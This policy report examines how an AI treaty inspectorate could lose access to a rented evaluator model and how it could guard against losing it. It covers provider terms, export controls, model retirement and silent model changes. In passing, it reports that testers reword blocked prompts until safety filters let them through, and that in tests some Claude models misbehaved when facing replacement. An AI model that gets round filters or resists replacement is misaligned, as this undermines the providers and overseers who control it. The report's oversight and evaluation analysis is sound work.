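# How an international AI inspectorate could lose access to a foreign company's model, and how it could guard against it

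## What an AI inspectorate would rent, and who could take it away

An AI inspectorate is an international body that checks whether states and companies keep to an agreement on artificial intelligence. Such an agreement might forbid companies from releasing a powerful model widely until tests have shown that the risks are manageable. Testers already use other AI models for much of their work, and an inspectorate would probably do the same. It would rent a strong model from one of the few companies that make them and use it to test the systems of several states, some of them rivals.

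Renting a foreign company's model makes an inspectorate vulnerable. The company is subject to the law of one state, and either the company or that state could end the rental in the middle of an inspection.

In this report, the *evaluator model* is the AI model the inspectorate uses as its tool, and the *inspected model* is the AI system being tested. The *provider* is the company that makes the evaluator model and runs or licenses it. The *home state* is the state whose law binds the provider. A *cutoff* is any loss of the evaluator model that the inspectorate did not choose.

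### Proposals for an inspectorate

No such inspectorate exists. On 22 September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Two months later the head of the UN was still pressing states to set up safeguards within a year (Euronews, 2026, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*). The United States and China have agreed to hold a governmental dialogue on AI, but binding agreements with strong enforcement are probably out of reach for now, according to a Carnegie Endowment essay (2026). The technology is not ready either, though Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) thought in *Verification for International AI Governance* that inspectors could verify rules on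 AI work in data centres within a few years if states made a serious effort.

The closest proposals differ on who should inspect. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, examined 99 compliance mechanisms in arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015 and found three kinds of inspector: states that inspect each other, a new organisation that the treaty creates, and an existing organisation that lends its staff. In treaties between two states, 95% of the mechanisms had the parties inspect each other. Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, in *Who Watches?*, used the same data and reported that in multilateral treaties, 53% of the mechanisms had the parties inspect each other, 26% used bodies created by treaty, and 21% used outside organisations.

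AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside AI laboratories. The draft treaty text in If Anyone Builds It's *Article IX* would instead have a new international agency embed auditors in selected high-risk organisations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues also want a purpose-built organisation, modelled on the chemical weapons inspectorate in The Hague.

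This choice largely decides whether a foreign cutoff is a danger at all. An American inspector in a Chinese laboratory can bring an American model. A treaty body has no AI industry behind it and has to get its model from somebody else's. Yet treaty bodies and other institutions tend to get the most contentious work: in the data that Chennery and colleagues used, they carried out 9 of the 13 challenge inspections. (Thirteen is a small number.)

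### Why inspectors would use a model at all

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of running technical tests. Programmers can write fixed tests in advance, which takes much foresight. Human inspectors can design each new test in light of the last result, but they may remember a company's secrets after they leave. AI agents can adapt in the same way, and operators can wipe the agents' memory afterwards. Baker and colleagues thought it unclear when agents would be capable and reliable enough for the job.

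In October 2025 the AI company Anthropic released Petri, an open-source toolbox in which one AI model tests another, and the UK's AI Security Institute has since made it a major part of how it checks whether models tend to sabotage AI research. Anthropic wrote that it automated this testing because the possible behaviours of a modern model far exceed what researchers can test by hand. An inspectorate would also have a staffing reason to automate. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

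Testing is only part of an inspectorate's work. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest that AI could review a developer's code for compliance and report only the result. They also imagine an "evaluations bot" that rival states build together and both trust. Such a bot might spare the inspectorate from having to rent a company's model, but in 2024 they thought this kind of confidential AI work was one to four years away. At least one government supports the general idea. In September 2025, President Trump proposed an AI verification system for the treaty that bans biological weapons, according to *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* in Georgetown Security Studies Review.

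The inspectorate probably couldn't train a good model of its own. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* says only a small number of companies have the computing power and tools to do so. A weak model would also limit inspections. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) reports a result from Petri's developers that an evaluator model's own capability limits how much it can find.

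### One test, from request to finding

Suppose a treaty forbids AI coding assistants to carry out harmful instructions hidden among ordinary tasks. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to run almost exactly this test, so their experience shows where an inspectorate would depend on the provider.

1. An inspector writes a short instruction that names the behaviour to look for and the setting, and sends it to the evaluator model. This takes an *account*, which the provider can suspend.
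2. The evaluator model invents a scenario with a user, some files, a set of tools and a harmful order buried in the work. It plays all of these parts while the inspected model responds. Slater and colleagues allowed 60 turns per audit and ran 20 audits for each combination of models and conditions, so one combination could take 1,200 turns. An inspectorate with *API access* uses the model over the internet while the model stays on the *provider's computers*. Every turn is then a new request that the provider can decline.
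3. The provider's *safety filters* screen the requests. A test for harmful behaviour looks a lot like harmful behaviour, and filters stop some of it. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 served as evaluator in this test, requests came back "flagged for possible cybersecurity risk" and refused. Slater and colleagues had to leave GPT-5.6's audits out of their analysis of harmful compliance.
4. A second evaluator model, the judge, reads the transcript and scores it from 1 to 10. Slater and colleagues first gave this job to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, met a high rate of refusals, and switched to the average score of three models from other companies.
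5. Inspectors turn scores and transcripts into a written finding. Much of this can be automatic too. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4 could look through training data, question the inspected model and run a benchmark before it gave a risk score with reasons. A "super-auditor" then reviewed ten such audits and could investigate further. A human inspector would presumably still sign the result.
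6. The inspected state disputes the finding, and the inspectorate runs the test again. For a fair repeat it needs the same *model version*, which the provider may have changed or withdrawn.

Slater and colleagues lost one judge and part of their data to content filters, even though nobody was trying to obstruct them. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes dropping 32 of Petri's 181 stock test instructions, some of them because they set off content filters. An inspectorate could probably negotiate looser filters than an academic team gets, but the provider could withdraw that permission too.

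An inspectorate's findings can depend on which model it uses as evaluator. Slater and colleagues also tested for reward hacking, which here means using an unintended workaround on an impossible coding task. With Grok 4.5 as evaluator and no extra material, the two inspected models had average scores of 4.8 and 3.9. With GPT-5.6 as evaluator, the same two models scored at the bottom of the scale. An inspectorate that lost Grok and switched to GPT-5.6 would have reversed its finding although the inspected models had not changed. *When No Benchmark Exists* similarly found that the choice of evaluator was the main source of variation that did not cancel out when the researchers compared scores.

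Owning the testing software does not help much with any of this. Anthropic has handed Petri, one such tool, to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people across the industry will see its results as neutral. But Petri only runs the tests, and the models that serve as evaluator and judge still have to come from a provider.

### Three ways of holding a model

The inspectorate's risk of losing access depends on where the model's *weights*, the numbers it learns in training, are kept. Anyone with the weights and the right software and chips can run the model. The inspectorate could leave the weights with the provider and use the model through an API, license a copy to run on its own machines, or use an *open-weight model*, whose weights anyone can download.

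| Way of holding | Who can stop it | What still works the day after a cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| API access | The provider, at any request; the home state, by an order to the provider | Nothing |
| Licensed copy on the inspectorate's machines | The provider, by ending the licence or withholding new versions; the home state, by forbidding delivery or later support | The delivered copy, unless it needs the provider's permission to start (the legal right to use it may be gone) |
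| Open-weight model | Nobody can recall a downloaded copy; the developer can stop publishing new ones | Everything already downloaded |

For some jobs, an inspectorate may be able to use an open-weight model instead. The three judges that replaced Claude in the study by Slater and colleagues were all open models. However, open-weight models trail the best closed ones in capability by some months.

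Whoever controls the hardware can stop even an open-weight model, which nobody can recall once it is released. The United States restricts exports of high-end AI chips to more than a dozen countries, as Baker and colleagues noted in 2025. Harack and colleagues discuss a further form of control, in which chips need remote permission before they run at full capability. If the inspectorate used such chips, whoever controlled that permission could slow or stop any model running on them.

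Every API request would also send the inspected model's answers to a company that may compete with the model's developer, in a country that may be a rival of the developer's government. Few governments would accept that for a sensitive system. Harack and colleagues therefore describe a data centre on neutral ground, where both sides check the hardware and the staff. The developer's model and the inspectorate's own AI systems could run there side by side, and a human assessor might release only one bit per judgment, compliant or not. For extreme secrecy, they would disconnect the building from outside networks, which would make it impossible to use an outside API there. The arrangement that best protects the inspected company therefore requires the inspectorate to hold the evaluator model's weights, which providers guard more closely than almost anything else they own.

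### Losing the evaluator model and losing the inspected model

People who worry about access for AI inspectors usually mean access to the model being inspected. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least to be able to query a system and see its answers. Even that access is insecure at present. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) says outside evaluators work with the leading laboratories on a "limited, precarious and often remote basis". In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised one team of evaluators desks, badges and the right to publish key findings. That promise covers inspections of Anthropic and does not guarantee anyone access to Claude for inspecting other companies.

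The difference matters because a treaty can deal fairly directly with a refusal by the inspected side. A party that refuses access breaks its own obligation, and Baker and colleagues point out that other parties could presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. They could not presume one from a cutoff of the evaluator model, because the provider may have promised the treaty's members nothing, and closing an account in one country is not evidence about a model in another. The same state can still cause both losses, for example when the provider's home state is itself under inspection. Even then the safeguards differ, because a right of entry secures access to the inspected model but not to the evaluator model.

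### Four routes to a cutoff

The provider can refuse service, either to the inspectorate as a customer or to particular tests that break its usage rules.

It can also retire the model, or change it, after the inspectorate has built its methods around one version.

The company's home state can impose *export controls*, rules that require a government licence before goods, software or technology go to foreign places or persons. Government orders can also block online access. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

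The home state can also place the inspectorate or its staff under a *sanctions designation*, a listing that forbids anyone subject to that state's law from dealing with them. The United States has listed officials of the International Criminal Court in this way.

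## When the provider itself refuses or withdraws service

A provider can end an inspectorate's access without a government order. Its published terms let it choose its customers, restrict what they do with the model and suspend them, sometimes without warning. It can also reserve its strongest model for approved partners and exclude the inspectorate. An inspectorate would surely negotiate its own contract, but the negotiation would start from the published terms.

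### Who may be a customer

Providers list the countries they serve. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* require every customer to comply with such a list and to help Anthropic verify who it is and how it uses the model. RTÉ reported that by September 2025 Anthropic had barred companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran from its commercial services, citing "legal, regulatory, and security risks". OpenAI blocked API traffic from China in 2024, and Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) noted that ChatGPT and other OpenAI products were unavailable there.

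On 5 September 2025 Anthropic added a rule against serving any organisation more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region. The rule covers such firms' overseas operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025). The Decoder cited a Financial Times report that a growing number of Chinese firms used subsidiaries in Singapore to get American technology. Anthropic argued that authoritarian governments can compel such firms to share data, and that the firms could use its models to build tools for rival militaries.

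Anthropic's ban on companies majority-owned by Chinese entities took effect immediately and also covered access through other companies' cloud services, according to Outlook Business' *Anthropic Bars Companies Majority-Owned by Chinese Entities from Buying its AI Services*. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) described the ban as the first public move of its kind by a major American AI firm and said it could reduce revenue by hundreds of millions. A provider has therefore already cut off a whole class of paying customers without notice because of who owned them, despite the possible loss of revenue.

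An inspectorate with Chinese and Russian members would probably pass the rule's 50% ownership test, because nobody owns a treaty body. Location looks like the bigger problem. An inspector working inside a laboratory in Beijing would be calling the model from a country that the provider does not serve. The inspectorate could route those requests through its headquarters, but the provider might see that as the same kind of workaround as using a subsidiary in Singapore.

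### Suspension, notice and appeal

Anthropic's terms and the OpenAI Services Agreement of May 2025 give the companies similar powers to suspend a customer. The agreements differ more on ending the contract.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Ending the contract | For any reason, with 30 days' notice; at once if it reasonably believes the law forbids the service | If the customer leaves a serious breach uncured for 30 days, or closes or becomes insolvent |
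| Grounds for suspension | A suspected breach, a threat to the service, a legal bar, a material rise in cost, or a cutoff by one of its own suppliers | A breach, a legal requirement, or a security emergency |
| Warning before suspension | "Reasonable efforts" to give written notice | "Reasonable efforts", but none where that is "reasonably necessary" |
| Disputes | Informal talks for 45 days, then arbitration | Informal talks for 60 days, then arbitration |

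A customer with a long fixed term is therefore safer with OpenAI, which has no general right to end the contract early. The two companies differ little on suspension. Anthropic can suspend service without first proving a breach, as long as it "reasonably believes or determines" that one has happened.

A wrongful suspension would also cost the provider very little. Anthropic accepts no liability for the consequences of a suspension, and it caps most other claims at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. An inspectorate in Geneva or The Hague would have to take its dispute to a single arbitrator in Dublin, after 45 days of talks that might well outlast the inspection. The terms let the inspectorate seek an urgent court order, but an Irish court would then decide whether the inspection goes ahead.

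Anthropic's terms contain no right of appeal, but the company does hear appeals. On its transparency page, it reported 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals (about 3% of appeals) for the second half of 2025. Most of those accounts were presumably very different from a treaty body's. OpenAI's usage policies mention an appeals process, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents.

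### Models reserved for approved partners

An inspectorate with an account in good standing may still get only the public version of a model. In June 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5 was for everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had some safeguards lifted, was for a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Anthropic chose that group through Project Glasswing, which began in April with about 50 partners and later added about 150 more in over 15 countries, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak.

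An inspectorate using the restricted version would not always get its answers from Fable 5, because separate AI systems, called classifiers, screen requests. When they detect cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or an attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic informs the user each time and says this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. An inspectorate that tests for dangerous capabilities would work on those very topics, so a far higher share of its sessions would be affected. The classifiers would then determine how much of its evaluation each model did, and the choice of evaluator alone can change a finding.

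The safeguards have since become more precise. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September version is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities, but classifiers still redirect penetration testing (trial attacks on a system) and the writing of working exploits. The safeguards affected even Anthropic's own measurements. On one computer-use benchmark, Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where they intervened. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 also gives degraded answers to prompts about building cutting-edge AI, which is mostly what an inspector checking a treaty's ban on certain kinds of training would have to ask about.

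With the 5.1 release, Anthropic set out two programmes for vetted users, one for cybersecurity work and one for the life sciences. Neither obviously has a place for an arms control inspector, and it is unclear how an inspectorate would argue for admission. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes access rules that each laboratory sets ad hoc for different groups, and asks what recourse excluded groups have. The laboratories no longer make these decisions alone, because in July 2026 the White House began to dictate which companies and bodies get the newest models, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

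### The UK institute and Mythos 5.1

The UK's AI Security Institute, a well-established public evaluator, lost this kind of access in September 2026. It had tested earlier Anthropic models before release. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the institute, though it did give comparable American organisations access, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. No developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. Anthropic gave no reason publicly. Its announcement said only that the model was available to "a set of US organizations" and that it was working with the US government to widen access. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that Washington would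 become the only reviewer of frontier AI.

On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until US officials had tested them. The request probably explains why Anthropic reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute, which at first looked like the company's own decision, but Anthropic declined to comment and nobody has confirmed the link. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes an official's explanation, "Because they're American companies", and reports the official's claim that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That claim is hard to square with the British government's statement, carried in ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6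 Astra before its release in the same few weeks.

The US government then changed its position. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Telegraph report of 11 October that American developers could again share models early with the institute. The British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for this. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that he was "very confident" that the UK could test the latest models, but he also said that a country reliant on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

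The institute wanted to test Mythos 5.1 rather than use it as an inspection tool, but the case still shows how weak a foreign public evaluator's position can be. The institute belongs to a close ally of the United States, and Bloomberg describes it as the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models. But it had no right to the model, because developers had always shared their models voluntarily. It regained access through a minister's lobbying, which an inspectorate that answers to China as well as to US allies could hardly count on. Outsiders also took more than three weeks to learn that the US government was involved, so after a similar refusal an inspectorate might not know whether to complain to the company or to the state.

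Observers disagreed about its significance. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute called it "just the start of what is to come", because Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. But Anthropic was not refusing all foreign public bodies, since the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had just begun to test the older Mythos 5 after months of talks. Ed Newton-Rex, a campaigner on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make independent testing mandatory. Such a law would secure access to inspected models but not to evaluator models.

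### Breaching the terms by doing the job

Even a willing provider might have grounds to suspend an inspectorate, because inspection looks like several of the things that providers forbid.

Tests for dangerous capabilities resemble misuse, so filters blocked some of Slater and colleagues' requests. Repeatedly triggering filters may also lead the provider to reasonably believe that the customer is breaking the usage policy. Testers usually reword a blocked instruction until it passes. OpenAI forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations", which, read strictly, would include this rewording.

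A full inspection would send many thousands of requests with small variations, much as a company would for *distillation*, which means training a model on another model's outputs so that it picks up some of that model's abilities. Anthropic says distillers often work through thousands of fake accounts, so an inspectorate that uses a single verified account should be easy to tell apart. But measures against distillers can also affect other users. For example, new accounts on Fable 5.1 can no longer edit the earlier part of a conversation while keeping the record of Claude's reasoning, because distillers used such edits to extract the reasoning. An inspector might want to make the same kind of edit to rerun a test from the middle with one detail changed.

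The clauses on competitors may be the hardest to comply with. Anthropic forbids customers to use its service to train competing models or to support anyone else's attempt to do so. OpenAI forbids them to use its models' output to develop competing models, apart from permitted exceptions. If the inspectorate finds a fault and shows the developer the transcripts as evidence, the developer will want to train the fault away, and the transcripts are the obvious training data. Half of every transcript is the evaluator model's output, so by handing them over the inspectorate may be helping its provider's competitor in breach of contract. But if it withholds them, the inspected state cannot check the finding and has a good reason to reject it.

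### The provider's side

The security worry is serious because an inspectorate would need an account with loosened safeguards, which a thief or a disloyal inspector could use for attacks. In April 2026 the UK institute found that an early version of Mythos was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. A provider that switches off the filters for a customer will want another way to monitor that customer.

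A provider's monitoring of traffic conflicts with the inspectorate's duty to keep the inspected company's secrets. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it required all traffic to be stored for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. With Fable 5.1, it allowed eligible customers to go without storage for the time being and announced a system that keeps the data on the customer's own cloud, where the customer's staff do any human review by default. That would suit an inspectorate much better, if it qualified.

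Providers also have reason to fear that their model will leak through the inspected party. Anthropic says it has found large-scale attempts to distil Claude for competing models in authoritarian countries, and warns that others could release the copied abilities without safeguards. During an inspection, the inspected model receives every message the evaluator model writes. If the inspected model runs on its developer's own computers, the developer can record them all. But the amounts are small by the standards of distillation, and the inspectorate need not send the evaluator's private reasoning. Ordinary testing would probably reveal more about the inspectorate's methods than about how to build the evaluator. The risk grows if the inspectorate also hands over a judge model's written reasoning in bulk, so it is a better reason to limit what inspectors pass on than to refuse them service.

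A provider has to stop the service if its home state forbids it. Anthropic's terms let the company end the contract immediately when it reasonably believes this has happened. A cautious company may therefore withdraw before any court has confirmed that the service is forbidden.

Finally, an inspectorate would presumably inspect its own provider too, which could make the provider reluctant to serve it. RUSI notes that laboratories are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access to their models because the office is a regulator. Under terms like Anthropic's, a provider that disliked an inspection could end service with 30 days' notice, without alleging a breach.

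## When the model is retired or changed

Even a provider that values an inspectorate as a customer will eventually retire its model to free computing capacity for newer ones. Anthropic says in its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* that the cost of keeping models available rises roughly in line with their number. Retirement is the only cutoff that is certain to happen, though the provider usually announces the date in advance.

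### From release to shutdown

Companies release commercial models under version names, which often contain a date, as in "claude-opus-4-1-20250805". Anyone who uses that name should keep getting the same model. Companies also offer *aliases*, which point to the current version. Google pointed the alias "gemini-flash-latest" to one model in January 2026 and to its successor in May. An inspectorate that used the alias would have switched to a different evaluator model without changing its own software.

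Later the company marks the model as *deprecated*. The model still works, but the company recommends a replacement and normally sets a shutdown date. After that date, requests for the model fail at Anthropic and OpenAI, while Google's developer API often sends them to a newer model.

The companies promise different amounts of warning before retiring a model. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days for publicly released models, and every notice since December 2025 has run for 60 to 62 days. OpenAI promises six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants. It may give as little as two weeks for previews, and it can shorten any of these periods for safety or compliance reasons. As of May 2026, Google's business platform, Google Cloud, announced a model's retirement date only after releasing the next stable version, and it blocked new users a month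 before that date.

The table shows how long some recent models stay available on the companies' own APIs. For the Claude and GPT models, the start date comes from the version name. The later Google dates come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which reprints the company's announcements. In early December 2026, the end dates for GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 4 Argon had not yet passed.

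| Model | Start | Shutdown or rerouting | Lifespan | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 61 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 61 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | 14 January 2027 | 21 months | 3 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 months | 29 days |
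| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks | None logged |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 9 weeks | 14 days |

Published policies are only a rough guide to how long a model will stay available. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4.1, although the model seems to qualify for six, and a customer complained on OpenAI's forum that the shutdown came "without required notice". Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash with an introductory price valid until the end of December, then replaced the model in October. On 18 September Google said the Gemini 2.5 models were not deprecated and would run "until further notice", but it gave notice for two of them on 2 November.

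One seller may keep offering a model after another has retired it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as supported on 16 November, more than five weeks after the developer API had stopped serving it. Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude models on Bedrock. An inspectorate should therefore compare sellers as well as models.

The promises are weakest for some of the models an inspectorate would most want. Anthropic's promise of 60 days' notice applies to publicly released models, which may not include the restricted Mythos series. Anthropic deprecated Claude Mythos Preview on 9 June 2026 and has not yet set a retirement date. OpenAI's policy allowed just two weeks' notice for its cybersecurity model GPT-5.5-cyber-preview, because it counts as a preview, but OpenAI gave almost three months.

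Nobody has decided how often an AI inspectorate would inspect, but a yearly cycle is a reasonable guess, since the International Atomic Energy Agency reports its conclusions about nuclear material once a year. A model that lasts 14 months can serve in two yearly inspections only if the first takes place within two months of its release. Most year-to-year comparisons would then involve a change of evaluator. OpenAI's models last longer, which would give inspectors more time, but a model like Gemini 3.7 Flash could be retired in the middle of a single inspection. Inspectors might also need a model months later to repeat a test whose findings were disputed.

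### Why a better evaluator can damage the evidence

Suppose an inspected model has 50 faults and the evaluator model finds 80% of them, or 40. The provider then retires the evaluator, and its replacement finds 90%, or 45. The number of reported faults rises by five although the inspected model has not changed, and other states may accuse its developer of letting standards slip.

The same effect can hide progress. If the developer had repaired five faults between the two inspections, the new evaluator would find about 40 of the remaining 45. The record would show no improvement, so the developer would get no credit for the repairs.

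The two lists of faults also differ by more than their totals do. If the new evaluator is equally likely to find any of the 50 faults, it will on average find 36 of the 40 on the old list and 9 of the 10 that the old evaluator missed. The new list would therefore leave out four faults from the old one and add nine. A government that wanted to discredit the inspectorate could argue that the missing four had never been real.

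Inspectors could correct the totals if they knew what share of faults each evaluator finds. If the old evaluator finds 80% and reports 40, and the new one finds 90% and reports 45, both results imply 50 real faults. But inspectors can measure these detection rates only on cases where they already know the answer, and small samples give rough estimates. If the old evaluator finds 80 of 100 known faults, its true rate could plausibly be between 72% and 88%. Its 40 reported faults could then represent 45 to 56 real ones, a range wider than the difference the inspectors are trying to explain. With 1,000 known faults, the range would shrink to about 48 to 52. Even then, the measured rate may be too high, because faults that inspectors plant may be easier to find than natural ones.

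Real differences between evaluators can be much larger than in this example, as Slater and colleagues found with Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6. Some businesses have a similar problem. A customer wrote on Google's developer forum, in *Regarding the deprecation schedule for gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview*, that it uses the model's output as a strict criterion for decisions, so even minor shifts are a serious risk. Anthropic lists the loss of models for "ongoing and comparative studies" among the downsides of retiring them.

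### How to change evaluators without losing the record

An inspectorate can limit the damage if it prepares before the provider announces a shutdown.

1. **Freeze the version.** Inspectors use the full version name and never an alias. They also record everything else that shapes the answers, including their instructions, the testing software, the scoring guide and the settings. The provider may remove some of these settings. Anthropic's API version of 21 October 2026 no longer accepts "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into an answer, and Google deprecated the same setting in July. Testers often lower the temperature to make repeated runs more alike.
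2. **Keep a reference set of known cases.** The set should contain models with known faults, to measure how many an evaluator finds, and models without those faults, to measure false alarms. Open-weight models on the inspectorate's own machines would suit this purpose, because their developers cannot retire them. The provider's own testing service is a poor place to keep the set: OpenAI scheduled its Evals service to shut down on 30 November 2026.
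3. **Run the old and new evaluators side by side.** Both test the whole reference set with the same instructions, and the current inspected models too if their developers agree. OpenAI recommends a small version of this to its customers, who should send typical requests to both models and compare the outputs before they switch.
4. **Publish the correction.** The inspectorate reports both evaluators' detection rates and false alarms, with margins of error, and restates its earlier findings. In the invented example, it would publish the raw counts of 40 and 45, the estimate of 50 for both years, and the conclusion that it had found no evidence of change. It would also list the four faults that the new evaluator missed, and say whether the old evaluator's evidence for them still holds.

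If the side-by-side run covered 100 known faults with two evaluators, it would need 4,000 audits and up to 240,000 turns. This assumes 20 audits per fault for each evaluator, the number that Slater and colleagues used for each combination. Computers could probably finish within Anthropic's 60 days, but inspectors would also have to check doubtful scores and give member states a chance to object.

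It would be safer for an inspectorate to start comparing a model with its replacement when the replacement comes out than to wait for the deprecation notice. Claude Opus 4.5 has a version date of 1 November 2025, and Anthropic did not retire Opus 4.1 until the following August, so an inspectorate could have compared the two models for most of that time. It would have had only five weeks to compare Gemini 3.7 Flash with its replacement.

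Replacing the judge is easier than replacing the tester, because a new judge can score the saved transcripts of old audits, which lets inspectors correct several years of findings at once. A new tester has to hold new conversations with the inspected model, and the developer may have retired that version by then. The inspectorate therefore needs frozen versions of both the tester and the inspected model, but it can hardly expect two rival companies to follow the same retirement schedule.

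### Changes under the same name

None of this works if the inspectorate does not know its evaluator has changed. A provider can change the model's answers without changing its version name. It can tighten its safety filters, add its own instructions to the customer's, or send some requests to a different model. It can also compress the model by storing the weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run but can change some answers.

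A stricter filter alone could distort a finding. In the invented example, if the filter blocked a tenth of the tests at random, the old evaluator's count would fall from 40 to 36. The inspected model would seem to have improved unless the inspectors counted the blocked tests separately.

Providers announce some of these changes, but a customer can easily miss the announcement. OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant under its existing name, in both ChatGPT and the API, to make its answers easier to read and use fewer bullet points. That is harmless for most users, but a judge model might score the new style differently. When Google rerouted Gemini 3.7 Flash, requests under the old name still worked, but a different model answered them. An error message would have been better for an inspectorate, because it would have stopped the test before the new model's answers entered the record.

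In *Who Is Behind the Harness?*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University tried to detect substitutions from a model's behaviour. They studied coding agents, in which a remote model reads files, edits code and runs commands on the customer's machine. They wrote three pairs of coding tasks, and the two tasks in each pair have the same goal but differ in one condition. One pair shows whether the model checks its work after an edit, another shows how it recovers from a temporary failure, and the third shows what it does when the specification and the tests conflict. Together, the six runs form a behavioural fingerprint. The researchers collected fingerprints from model services they trusted and compared later ones with these.

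They tried the method on 24 models from eight families, in three different agent programs. When every model had a reference, the method identified the right one in 91% to 99% of cases, depending on the program. The researchers then added models from the same families that had no reference. Balanced accuracy, which gives known and unknown models equal weight, was about 80%. This harder test is closer to what an inspectorate would face, because an altered evaluator would usually be closely related to the original and have no reference. If a fifth of the checks on an unchanged model gave a false alarm, weekly checks would produce about ten false alarms a year.

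Even a more accurate method would not provide proof. Wang and colleagues call their verdicts "behavioral evidence, not remote attestation", meaning that they do not authenticate the model running on the provider's computers. Two models with different weights can behave alike on six tasks. A provider that recognised the tasks could send them to the genuine model and use a cheaper one for everything else. GhostPrint, a study that Wang and colleagues cite, showed that a provider can tune a weaker model to imitate another's fingerprint. The method also assumes that the customer got the right model when it collected the references.

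Inspectors could still use a fingerprint as a warning that the model may have changed. If the fingerprint shifted, they could rerun part of their reference set. If the detection rate had also changed, they could stop using the evaluator until the provider explained the change. They would not have to identify the new model to know that the old detection rates no longer applied. But they could not fairly accuse the provider of deception on this evidence.

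### Promises to preserve old models

On 4 November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models it uses heavily internally from then on. Anthropic wanted to be able to make old models available again, partly for research. It was also concerned about the models' welfare, and about tests in which some Claude models misbehaved when they faced replacement.

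There is little sign that other companies have made similar promises. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's steps went beyond anything he had seen at other AI laboratories. A user on OpenAI's forum, in the post *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, asked the company to publish a policy on what happens to the weights of deprecated models.

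Preserving a model does not give customers access to it. Anthropic has said only that it is exploring ways to keep some models available after retirement. It has done so once, with Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. Paying users can still use the model in Anthropic's app, and others can apply for API access, which the company intends to grant "liberally". But *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit Anthropic to similar steps for every future model. The company chose Opus 3 because its character was interesting to study and many users loved it. Those reasons would not help an inspectorate that relied on a less popular model.

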